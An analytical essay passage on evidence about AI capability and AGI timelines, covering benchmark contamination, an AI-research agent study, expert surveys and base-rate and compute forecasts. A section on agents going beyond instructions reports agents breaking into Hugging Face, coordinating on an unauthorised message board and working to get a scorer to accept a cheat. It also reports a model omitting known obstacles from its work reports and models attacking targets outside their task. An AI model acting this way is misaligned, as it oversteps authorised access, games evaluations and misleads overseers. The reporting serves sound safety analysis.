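Two cautions apply to results that companies announce themselves. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but a mathematician still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem and that the result matters (SiliconANGLE, 2026). A problem listed as unsolved may also already have a solution that nobody had noticed. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice-president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but it had found existing solutions that were missing from Bloom's catalogue.

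OpenAI's Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that it did not say how many. Ten solutions from 20 attempts would be much stronger evidence of ability than ten from 2,000. Because Epoch's 2 out of 68 counts the failures, it is more informative than a longer list of successes, even though it comes from a single model on a tight budget.

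Mathematicians are using AI more in their work. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution. In November, thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* mentioned a claimed Lean proof, obtained with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, but he had not yet assessed the proof.

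The Erdős proofs are hard to reconcile with a strong reading of Landgrebe and Smith's prediction, because proofs that nobody had written could not have been in the training data. They are also evidence against Penrose's broader belief that mathematical understanding depends on something no computation can reproduce, since a program running on ordinary chips found arguments that mathematicians had missed. They do not affect his narrower argument from Gödel's theorem, because none of them required a program to establish its own consistency. The theorem of van Rooij and colleagues concerns how difficulty grows with size, so no list of successes could refute it.

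### Faulty tests and flattering scores

Most benchmarks are much less secure than a list of open problems. SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard test of programming ability, consists of 500 real faults in public software projects. A model has to repair each one, and the project's own automatic tests check the repair. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, after its staff audited 138 problems that a strong model did not consistently solve. According to Landgrebe and Smith's account of the audit, 59.4% of these had serious flaws, including tests that rejected correct repairs. Models from several developers could also reproduce some of the official solutions without looking anything up, a strong sign of benchmark contamination (test answers in the training data).

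Tests that reject correct work make a model look worse than it is, while memorised answers make it look better. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the set. If correct repairs always failed on these problems, a model that had not memorised answers could score at most 84%, and a higher score would suggest memorisation. Some of the flawed problems were probably solvable, so the true limit is likely higher.

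SWE-bench Pro uses code that its makers kept off the public internet. When it was released, leading models scored about 23% on it, while comparable models scored over 70% on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith point out that the new tasks were also longer and harder, so contamination of the training data explains only part of the gap.

Contamination is difficult to detect from outside. In one study that Landgrebe and Smith cite, researchers hid a wrong option in multiple-choice questions, and some commercial models could guess it, which is hard to explain unless they had seen the questions. A review of 55 studies found no detection method that worked reliably in all cases.

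Developers can also choose which results to publish. Some companies privately entered many versions of a model in Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers, and published only the best score. If a company enters ten equally good versions, and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 15 points too high.

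Landgrebe and Smith connect these problems with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. Their criticism is strong for old public tests, weaker for private games, and much weaker for the Erdős results, where the questions had no known answers to memorise and Epoch published the failures.

### Research without a scorecard

A proof is either valid or not, and a player can see when a game level is over. Much research has no such signal, because the researcher has to decide what would count as a good answer.

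Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by giving an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each of two AI papers that had been submitted to a leading conference but not yet made public. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional money for computing and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers, and who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the results as they would any submission.

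The two papers scored 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, and both were rejected. The agents did all the programming and ran all the experiments without human help, and they proposed ideas close to the original authors' ideas. But they dismissed those ideas based on small or artificial datasets, and presented weak negative results as discoveries. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never seriously changed course after that. They finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

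The agents sent drafts to other AI systems for review dozens of times. The reviews identified many of the faults that the human graders later found, and none recommended acceptance. The agents usually responded by adding a caveat and carrying on. They also broke clear rules about paper length, which is a more ordinary failure than bad scientific judgement and probably easier to fix.

Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew they were reading machine-written work and may have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and his co-author Arvind Narayanan had already argued that AI will transform the economy slowly, so the result suits their view, though they published most of the material for others to judge. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own software, went wrong in nearly all the same ways. Nobody has published results from the same test for Astra.

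This is the best recent evidence for Jaeger's prediction about ill-defined problems. METR's finding that its researchers had no use for evaluations designed by models agrees with that prediction. But this evidence is about systems in the summer of 2026, while Jaeger's claim is about all programs. In March, a sceptic could have cited ARC-AGI-3 scores below 1% just as confidently.

### How often people still step in

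OpenAI's October figures mean that the agent needed a person's help or did not finish in about two-thirds of research tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of ordinary computer use.

Robots doing physical work also need supervision. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that a Google DeepMind robot system sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. If a line handled 1,000 parts a day, someone would have to deal with about 40 of them.

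The rate of human intervention can fall even when agents still need help. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested worked for six days without human help, although they would have benefited from it. People also intervene less when they don't know that anything is wrong. According to thezvi, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports on its work.

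### Agents that went beyond their instructions

In July 2026, some of the agents OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a benchmark of computer-security tasks, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board.

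OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and around 700 took part in the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) says the agents found a general way to cheat within four hours and then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and refused to join.

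The Decoder reports that OpenAI first said the agents had wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions. METR's investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the scoring program worked. The evidence for either motive is imperfect, since it comes largely from the agents' own records, and 7% of the transcripts METR examined were fake. METR has also recorded dozens of smaller incidents across all the major AI companies.

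Later tests gave conflicting results on how common such behaviour is. After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without OpenAI's product safeguards, did so 48% of the time, while Astra never did. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, got the opposite ranking. The Next Web reported in September that in the institute's simulations, with OpenAI's security filters switched off, a pre-release version of Astra carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol.

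The conditions differed, so both results may be accurate. A model may also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested, and thezvi describes GPT-6 Astra as already highly aware of when someone is evaluating it. A 0% score on a test modelled on one famous incident is therefore weak evidence about what the model would do elsewhere.

### Whose goal was it?

Suppose a manager tells an employee to raise the company's customer-satisfaction score, and the employee breaks into the survey firm to find out how it calculates the score. She has gone far beyond her instructions, but she did it to pursue the goal her manager gave her. If the manager told her to cut delivery times instead, she would lose interest in the survey firm.

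A final goal of her own, by contrast, would turn up in unrelated assignments, and she would pursue it even when doing so lowered her score. The motive METR inferred for the Hugging Face attack fits the survey case much better. The agents had a benchmark to pass, and they took extraordinary and unauthorised steps to get past its scoring program. The attack is strong evidence of operational independence, since hundreds of agents organised themselves for days without direction, but weak evidence that they had any final goal of their own.

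The distinction is less clear than it looks in this example. OpenAI wanted an accurate measurement of its agents' abilities, but the agents were not trying to provide one. Training that rewards high scores may give a model a lasting tendency to seek them, whatever the user wants. A tendency that persisted across tasks and overrode explicit instructions would be closer to a goal of the model's own than a single improvised shortcut is, even though it came from training. To find out whether a model has such a tendency, researchers would have to change the assignment and the reward separately and see which one the behaviour followed.

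What the incident shows about agency also depends on which account of agency one accepts. Dennett could readily treat the agents as having beliefs and desires, because their behaviour makes sense if they wanted to satisfy the scoring program. Barandiaran and colleagues set conditions for agency, one of which is interactional asymmetry, and Barandiaran and Almendros had found that language models only partly met it. Agents that keep up an unauthorised message board for days come much nearer to meeting it. They still don't produce or maintain themselves, and they have no norm that arises from doing so.

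For that reason, no incident of this kind could refute Jaeger, even if a program with no task pursued an unexpected project for months. Searle could likewise accept every proof and game and still deny that the machine understood any of them.

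## What surveys and forecasting panels rest on

Tests of current AI systems don't show when AGI might arrive, so people often turn to surveys of AI researchers. The longest-running series comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. The forecast year depends heavily on how the surveyors word the question and combine the replies.

### How the AI Impacts surveys work

AI Impacts surveys researchers who have recently published at leading AI conferences or in leading AI journals. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 of the 1,634 researchers contacted in the first round replied, or 21%. The latest round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for it and got 2,052 replies, about 10%, then removed people it had invited by mistake. The researchers answered in December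 2024, so they had seen none of the 2026 systems.

AI Impacts tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, so a war, a ban or an agreed slowdown could delay HLMI by decades without making anyone's forecast wrong. If there is a one-in-five chance of a disruption that rules out HLMI before 2047, an even chance by 2047 falls to 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The assumption matters more now that the head of Anthropic has asked the whole industry to slow down.

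AI Impacts asks for dates in two ways, described in its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). In a fixed-probability question, respondents are given a probability and name a year, such as the year by which HLMI has a 50% chance of existing. In a fixed-year question, they are given a year and estimate the probability. Answers to both should fall on the same curve, but people tend to give later dates when they start from the year. In the 2016 round, Grace reported, the median respondent put a 50% chance of HLMI 40 years away. Other respondents, asked how likely HLMI was within 40 years, gave a median answer of 30%. AI Impacts merges the results from both forms.

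AI Impacts combines respondents' curves by averaging their probabilities rather than their dates, so the result can describe a belief that nobody holds. If five of ten respondents were certain that HLMI would arrive by 2035 and the other five were certain that it wouldn't arrive before 2100, the average would be 50% for every year in between. If one person switched groups, the combined median would jump by 65 years. Real answers are spread more smoothly than this, but the averaged curve still mixes each person's uncertainty with disagreement between people.

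Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* combined the years respondents gave for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The median was 2040 and the mean was 2081. Respondents could pick any year up to 5000 or tick "never", so answers could fall much further after the median than before it. In a sample of 170, changing one answer from 2040 to 5000 raises the mean by about 17 years and barely moves the median.

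### Every task and every occupation

AI Impacts asks some respondents about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task, and others about full automation of labour, which covers every occupation. The table gives the year by which the probability in each combined forecast reaches 50%.

| Survey taken | Respondents | Response rate | HLMI | Full automation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
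| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

(Some accounts give 2060 for HLMI in 2022.)

Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. Full automation could therefore arrive before HLMI but should not arrive after it. The survey's answers put full automation at least half a century after HLMI every time. Different people answered the two questions, so individual respondents may not have contradicted themselves. But AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so a difference between the two groups is very unlikely to explain so large a gap.

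One possible explanation is that many respondents considered slow adoption, even though the occupation question tells people to "think feasibility, not adoption". In *AI Impacts Survey*, a commentary on the 2023 round, thezvi asks whether respondents really expect AI that does everything better than people to sit largely unused for generations. For much of that time, AI would be doing AI research better and more cheaply than humans.

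The order of the questions may also matter. Grace and colleagues first asked the 774 people in the occupation group to estimate when four particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) could be automated. Someone who has just imagined a machine performing surgery may find it easier to think of a job that would be harder to automate. "Every task" is more abstract and may make people think of one very clever system instead of many difficult cases, though nobody has established that either effect occurs.

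The gap between the forecasts for HLMI and full automation is much smaller for early dates. In 2023, respondents forecast a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 10% chance of full automation by 2037, ten years later. Most of the disagreement is about how long the hardest cases will take, and respondents have the least evidence about those cases.

According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the project found early on that answers were sensitive to how questions were worded, so it has kept several wordings in every round. Careless drafting is not the obvious cause, since the project also had test respondents talk through the questions aloud as they answered, to find out how they understood them.

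Most respondents probably have no settled date in mind and work one out when asked. Such a date can still contain information, as a guess about a building's height does, but the wording effect sets a minimum for the error. In every round, that effect has been larger than the 19-year shift in the HLMI date between 2016 and 2024.

Changes over time are also harder to interpret than they seem. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved two years earlier, while the date for full automation moved 26 years later. Since 2022 both have moved earlier, HLMI by 17 years and full automation by 66. This shared shift is better evidence that respondents changed their minds than either date is of when such machines will arrive.

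In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski recommends reporting two points on the curve instead of the median. He pools the 2023 answers about tasks and occupations and gets a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This range is wide enough to reflect the contradiction between the two questions, though pooling doesn't remove it. The often-quoted 2047 comes from the HLMI question alone.

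### Who answers

When Grace posted *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), a reader objected that 15% was a low response rate. Researchers who weren't very worried about AI risks might not have opened the survey and would probably have answered differently. AI Impacts pays respondents partly to reduce this problem, but its latest survey had an even lower response rate.

With so few replies, a modest difference between those who answer and those who don't would matter a great deal. Suppose half of the respondents expect HLMI before 2042, but only 40% of the people who ignored the invitation do. At a 10% response rate, the share among everyone invited is

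0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.41

so the true median would be later than 2042.

The surveys could also be biased towards late dates. Portfolio notes that staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because their employers publish less and less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds people to survey. Those staff have seen the newest systems, and many of them expect early dates. But people seldom make a career of something they think will fail, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that surveys of AI researchers may over-represent optimists about what AI can achieve.

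Müller and Bostrom reported their survey groups separately, which gives some idea of the size of such effects. The median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2040 among people from a conference on AGI and 2048 among people from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI. For a 90% chance, the medians were 2065 and 2080. The eight-year gap at 50% is much smaller than the gap later surveys found between asking about "tasks" and asking about "occupations". The computer scientist Toby Walsh pointed out in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that the AGI group had also been the keenest to take part, and that only 29 of the 170 respondents came from the list of the 100 most-cited AI authors.

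### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute avoids some of these problems by surveying the same panel repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and members of the public. The panel initially included 68 economists, 119 people who worked on AI policy and 60 superforecasters, people whose predictions in earlier forecasting tournaments on world events were unusually accurate.

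The panel's AGI forecast from spring 2026 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. The table multiplies each of the forecast's probabilities by 0.8, which moves the year by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving from 2050 to the later 2050s.

| By the end of | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
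| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047, which makes their overall chance about 40% by that year.

Multiplying medians only approximates the panel's median chance of AGI by 2050. For example, three panelists might put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%, 95% and 60%, and the chance that it arrives by 2050, if it arrives before 2100, at 20%, 50% and 80%, respectively. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panelists' individual chances of AGI by 2050 are 16%, 47.5% and 48%, with a median of 47.5%. Calculating the error in the real panel's figure would require the individual answers.

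The panel also forecasts that more than half of its own members will agree that AGI exists, which is slightly different from forecasting AGI itself. This provides a definite way to settle a question about the distant future, but a machine could meet the definition for years before most panelists accepted it, or they could be persuaded too soon. The Forecasting Research Institute also words the standard in two ways on the same page. The main text requires a system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional, while a footnote requires it to outperform "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

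In an earlier question of this kind, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and asked experts what percentage of the panel would choose each as the best match when the time came. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute first reported as though it were the probability of rapid progress. The pseudonymous blogger titotal objected in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. If every expert were certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" and everyone else would choose "slow", the average answer would be 23%, yet no expert would see any chance of "rapid" being the panel's most common choice. The institute has since corrected the wording of its report, according to an update to *Introducing LEAP*.

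This objection applies less to the AGI forecast, because forecasters estimate the probability of a definite event, that there will be a majority, rather than the size of a share. Asking people what others will think also has some merit, since they may be more candid than when they speak for themselves.

On a scale that ranks technologies by their effect on society, the panel's experts gave AI on average a 24% chance of reaching the level of agriculture by 2040 and an 11% chance of reaching the level above, that of the rise of humans. Together that is 35%, well above the roughly 20% chance of AGI by 2039 that the panel's figures imply. Some experts evidently think AI could transform society without outperforming professionals in every desk job.

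### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter a forecast and revise it at any time. Its best-known questions about AGI list tests that a single system must pass, to avoid arguments over definitions.

Metaculus requires a "weakly general" AI to pass a Turing test of the kind once used for the Loebner Prize, a chatbot competition, and score at least 90% on a Winograd schema test. The AI must also match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, and learn to explore the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play.

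The question about the "first general AI system" sets much harder tests. The system must pass as human for two hours while judges try to expose it through text, images and sound. It must also assemble a complicated model car from its instructions, average at least 90% on a broad test of knowledge, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt. Neither question requires the system to have goals of its own.

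In 2020 the Metaculus median for the harder question was about 50 years away, and by early 2025 it was around 2031. In July 2026, Metaculus's list of questions showed October 2032 for the harder question and August 2028 for the weaker one. The median for general AI had therefore moved later by a year or so since early 2025, while researchers at the AI Futures Project had moved their dates earlier.

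The tests help explain why these dates differ from everyone else's. The model car task requires manual dexterity, so a system that could do all the world's desk work could still fail. The weaker question combines exam problems that models mastered long ago with a video game and a competition that is no longer held. Someone must also run one system through every test, so forecasters are partly predicting when anyone will do that.

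AI Impacts tells respondents to assume that science continues undisturbed. Metaculus doesn't set this condition, so its dates should already allow for bans and wars. But its forecasters decide for themselves whether to take part, and people who think AGI is a confused idea have little reason to estimate when it will arrive.

### Doubts about present methods

In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of the 475 respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI. People often cite this result as evidence that AGI is far away, but the question was whether this method would work, not when AGI would arrive.

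It is also unclear what counts as scaling up current approaches. Companies have kept making models larger, but they have also changed how models are trained and added tools and ways of storing notes. If AGI came from a language model with a new kind of memory, the 76% could disagree about whether they had been right.

In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, 52.4% of the 103 researchers thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough. Playtech reports that 22.3% of the same researchers thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. Together, these three groups make up 66% of the sample. Since 52.4% and 66% add up to 118.4%, at least 18.4% of the sample, or 19 researchers, must have thought both that AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough and that it was already here or at most five years off.

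The poll defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, which is a far lower bar than HLMI. The lower bar, nearly two more years of progress, and the tiny sample may be enough to explain why the poll's dates are so much earlier than those from AI Impacts.

### How the panels have done so far

None of the long-range forecasts can be scored yet, but panels have also answered questions about the next few years. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 80 experts and 89 superforecasters answered 172 questions, some of them about AI. In July 2025 AI systems performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school mathematicians. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts in the field 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute,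 2025).

Even a good forecaster should expect a few surprises like this in 172 questions. The miss would mean little if panels had erred about as often in the other direction. But on measures of AI ability, most of the well-documented misses are in the same direction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

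Forecasts in the spring 2026 survey appeared too low even sooner. The institute asked for the longest time horizon at 80% success that any model would reach on METR's tasks by the end of the year. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported a time horizon of 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos.

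The experts' forecast for 2026 followed almost exactly the pace METR had first measured. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours takes 1.2 doublings, and fitting those into the rest of the year means one about every seven months. Their mistake was to use the long-run average when more recent models were improving faster. Their longer-range forecast was slower than even that average. Another 1.2 doublings would take the horizon from 3.4 hours to 8 by autumn 2027 at seven months each, but the median expert gave even odds only by 2030. Superforecasters said 2028 and the public 2037.

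The experts could still be right about the eight-hour mark if progress slows sharply. METR's tasks are tidier than most work, so the experts could underestimate AI's scores on them and still be right about how soon machines will do people's jobs.

Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average impact that the panel's experts expected from AI by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on the ten-point scale of technologies, and the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The forecast date for HLMI has also moved earlier in every round of the AI Impacts survey. Forecasters who expect to revise a forecast in a particular direction should do so now, so a long run of revisions in the same direction suggests that people are reacting too slowly. Three revisions by partly different people are only weak evidence of this, however, and the date for full automation moved later in one of them.

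Building AI and forecasting it call for different knowledge. A researcher may know why a robot hand drops a cup but have no special insight into how much investors will spend on chips in 2035 or what a rival laboratory has not published. The superforecasters developed their skill mostly on questions about world events that were settled within a year or so. The experts were less wrong than the superforecasters in the mathematics case, but the superforecasters were closer to the trend on METR's eight-hour mark. Neither group has a record on AGI itself, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out, so nobody can check their calibration.

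Knowledge of the field doesn't produce agreement either. When the panel considered whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% and another quarter at only 30%. (The seven original problems, one of which is the Riemann hypothesis, each carry a million-dollar prize.)

In a survey about AI in 2025, people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted the year's progress about as well as those who expected it later, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The second group did slightly better, but the difference was small enough to be chance, so the survey doesn't settle whose long-term forecasts to trust. To show how far apart serious forecasters can be, Epoch AI cites Eli Lifland, whose median for AGI was then about 2031, and Ege Erdil, a founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is several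 decades away. Two people can agree on next year's test scores and still differ by decades about AGI, because they disagree about how much of the world's work a system with those scores could do.

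## Forecasts from base rates and computing power

Some forecasts avoid disagreements about what test scores mean by not using the scores. Tom Davidson forecast AGI from how long people have been trying to build it and how often comparable efforts succeed. Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it might take to train a world-changing AI and when somebody could afford it. Both worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation that wanted to know how soon to prepare for advanced AI.

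### Seventy years of trying

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) asked what chance someone isolated since 1956, the year AI began as a field, should give AGI in the years ahead. AGI here means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human for no more money. The person has heard only how much effort goes into AI research and that nobody has built AGI.

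Davidson's simplest model treats each year of research as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success. Every failure is some evidence that the chance is low. If the person gave the first year a chance of 1/m, then after n failed years the chance for the next one is

1 / (m + n)

so the chance of another failure is (n + m − 1) / (n + m). For the year after that, both numbers go up by one. Multiplying k of these fractions cancels everything except the first numerator and the last denominator, so the chance of no AGI in the next k years is

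(n + m − 1) / (n + k + m − 1)

Counting from 1956, n = 70 in 2026, and a forecast to 2100 has k = 74. Someone who gave the first year even odds (m = 2) gets a 71/145, or 49%, chance of no AGI by 2100, and so a 51% chance of AGI. The last column of the table gives the chance that a field just starting would succeed within 74 years, which shows how much the seventy years without success matter.

| Chance given to the first year | Chance for the next year, after 70 failures | AGI by 2100 | Success in 74 years with no failures so far |
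|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/72 | 51% | 99% |
| 1/100 | 1/170 | 30% | 43% |
| 1/300 | 1/370 | 17% | 20% |
| 1/1000 | 1/1070 | 6% | 7% |

The forecast depends heavily on the starting assumption about how hard AGI is. Seventy years of failure count strongly against an expectation of quick success, but they barely change the forecast of someone who always thought AGI would take centuries. People who say that AGI can't be near because researchers have tried for so long are therefore relying mostly on how hard they thought the problem was to begin with.

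The row that starts at 1/2 is the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to calculate how confident we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow. Davidson rejects it for AGI because it implies a 91% chance of success within the first ten years. If a trial lasts a month instead of a year, the chance over the same ten years rises to 99%, though the choice of trial length should not affect the forecast.

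He looked for a better starting point in the history of other hard problems. He listed 11 successes of science and engineering, which took a median of 75 years. After adjusting for the failures this list leaves out, he got a cautious estimate of 1/300 and an optimistic one of 1/50. Because inventions that transform work and society are so rare, he thought the figure should be below 1/130. Famous mathematical conjectures have about a 1/170 chance of being solved in any given year, though he doubted that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with a central estimate of 1/300, and called all of these arguments fairly weak.

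A starting chance of 1/300 means even odds that AGI would take more than 299 years, or until about 2255.

Oddly, the model makes AGI more likely in the first year of research than in any later year. Davidson tried versions in which several independent things must all be in place before AGI is possible. With the chance of success over the first century held constant, requiring two things instead of one raised his estimate for 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4%, because it shifted probability from the early decades to later ones. But this version includes no assumption about how many of the requirements are still unmet. Someone confident that several are still missing, such as learning after training and reliable memory, could reasonably give a lower estimate.

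### Counting researchers and computation

Calendar years are a crude measure of effort, since far more people work on AI now than in 1960. In another version, a trial is a 1% increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI. Davidson assumed this total was growing by 11% a year, which makes about ten trials a year. At 4.3%, the growth rate he took as typical of research, there would be about four.

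In a third version, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation that anyone has used to develop a single AI system. Between 1956 and 2020 the price of computation fell by a factor of about 100 billion, and by 2020 developers were also spending much more, so this version has the most trials still to come. Davidson's results for AGI by 2036 were:

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
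|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more research | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The last column starts in 2000 because computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable around then. Someone who thinks earlier attempts never had a real chance has little reason to count them as failures.

He combined the versions using weights he chose by intuition, and put the chance of AGI at 8% by 2036 (range 1 to 18%) and 20% by 2100 (range 5 to 35%).

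These forecasts date from the end of 2020. Davidson calculated that five more years without AGI would lower his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8% to 4.6%, and those years have now passed. This update counts only the failure to build AGI, so it would be the same whether AI had learned to prove new theorems in that time or had made no progress.

### From the brain to a date

Cotra's method does use one fact about progress in AI, that systems get better with more computation. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) tried to estimate when transformative AI (TAI) would arrive. She defined TAI in an interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), as AI that would make the economy grow ten times as fast. This definition is based on AI's effects rather than its abilities, so TAI might not arrive at exactly the same time as AGI.

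Her model, whose parts *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* lists, works like this:

1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. Since nobody knows, give a range of amounts and a probability for each.
2. Forecast how much a developer would spend on one training run in each future year.
3. Forecast how much computation a dollar will buy. Multiplying by the spending gives the amount that someone could afford.
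4. Forecast how quickly better algorithms will reduce the amount required.
5. Find the year in which the affordable amount overtakes the required amount. Doing this for every amount in the range gives a probability for each date.

The "biological anchors" are estimates for step 1. The smallest is the computation that a brain performs while a person grows up. Carlsmith thought that 10^15 operations a second was more likely than not enough to match a brain. If a brain does the equivalent of that, 30 years (about 10^9 seconds) come to 10^24 operations. The largest is the computation that all nervous systems in evolutionary history performed, which Davidson, quoting Cotra's draft, gives as 10^41 operations.

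Between these lie estimates for training a network that does about as much computation as a brain. The cost is roughly

operations per second × seconds per training example × number of examples

Some skills need long examples, because a learner has to wait to find out whether it did well. A reader's comment under Cotra's later update gives her median number of examples as 22 trillion. With that number and 10^15 operations a second, examples lasting one second would bring the total to about 2 × 10^28 operations. Examples lasting an hour would take 8 × 10^31, and examples lasting a year 7 × 10^35. (Cotra calls this length a horizon, but it is a feature of the training and not METR's measure of what a finished model can do.)

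The 2020 report gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. In Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky, one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, called the report the most informative forecast of transformative AI he knew of.

Two years later Cotra moved her forecast dates earlier. Readers of her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) quote her new probabilities as 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. Her main reason was that she no longer thought a model had to do nearly everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. She thought automating most machine learning research would be enough, since a tenfold speed-up there could turn ten years of further work into one. The narrower job also made short training examples seem more plausible.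 Shortening them from an hour to a second cuts the requirement in the formula above by a factor of 3,600.

One reader noticed that the new figures implied a nearly 4% chance of transformative AI a year in the late 2030s but only 1% a year in the 2040s. Cotra replied that the boom in spending couldn't last, so if it didn't produce transformative AI, computing power would grow more slowly afterwards and the yearly chance would fall. The reader accepted that spending would slow but doubted that anyone could know it would happen around 2040.

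### How the inputs fared

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026) compares the growth forecasts in steps 2 to 4 with Epoch AI's data on what happened. The comparison uses effective computation, the amount of computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Cotra had expected effective computation to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year. It grew by a factor of 10.7, because each year developers used about 3.6 times as much computation and better algorithms made that computation about 3 times as efficient.

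Her forecasts of spending and hardware prices were close, but she didn't account for companies doing longer training runs. Her largest error was on algorithms, whose efficiency she expected to improve by about 30% a year. It tripled each year instead.

Cotra had relied mainly on a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of programs that classify photographs. Between 2012 and 2019, the computation needed to match one early program fell by a factor of 44, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate, halving every two and a half years, because researchers had been working directly on that benchmark and nobody could yet work directly on transformative AI. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and classifying photographs was an easy one. She had said that she spent less time on this input than on any other.

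An error in a growth rate compounds. After six years, a quantity that grows 10.7 times a year will be about 700 times larger than one that started at the same size and grew 3.6 times a year.

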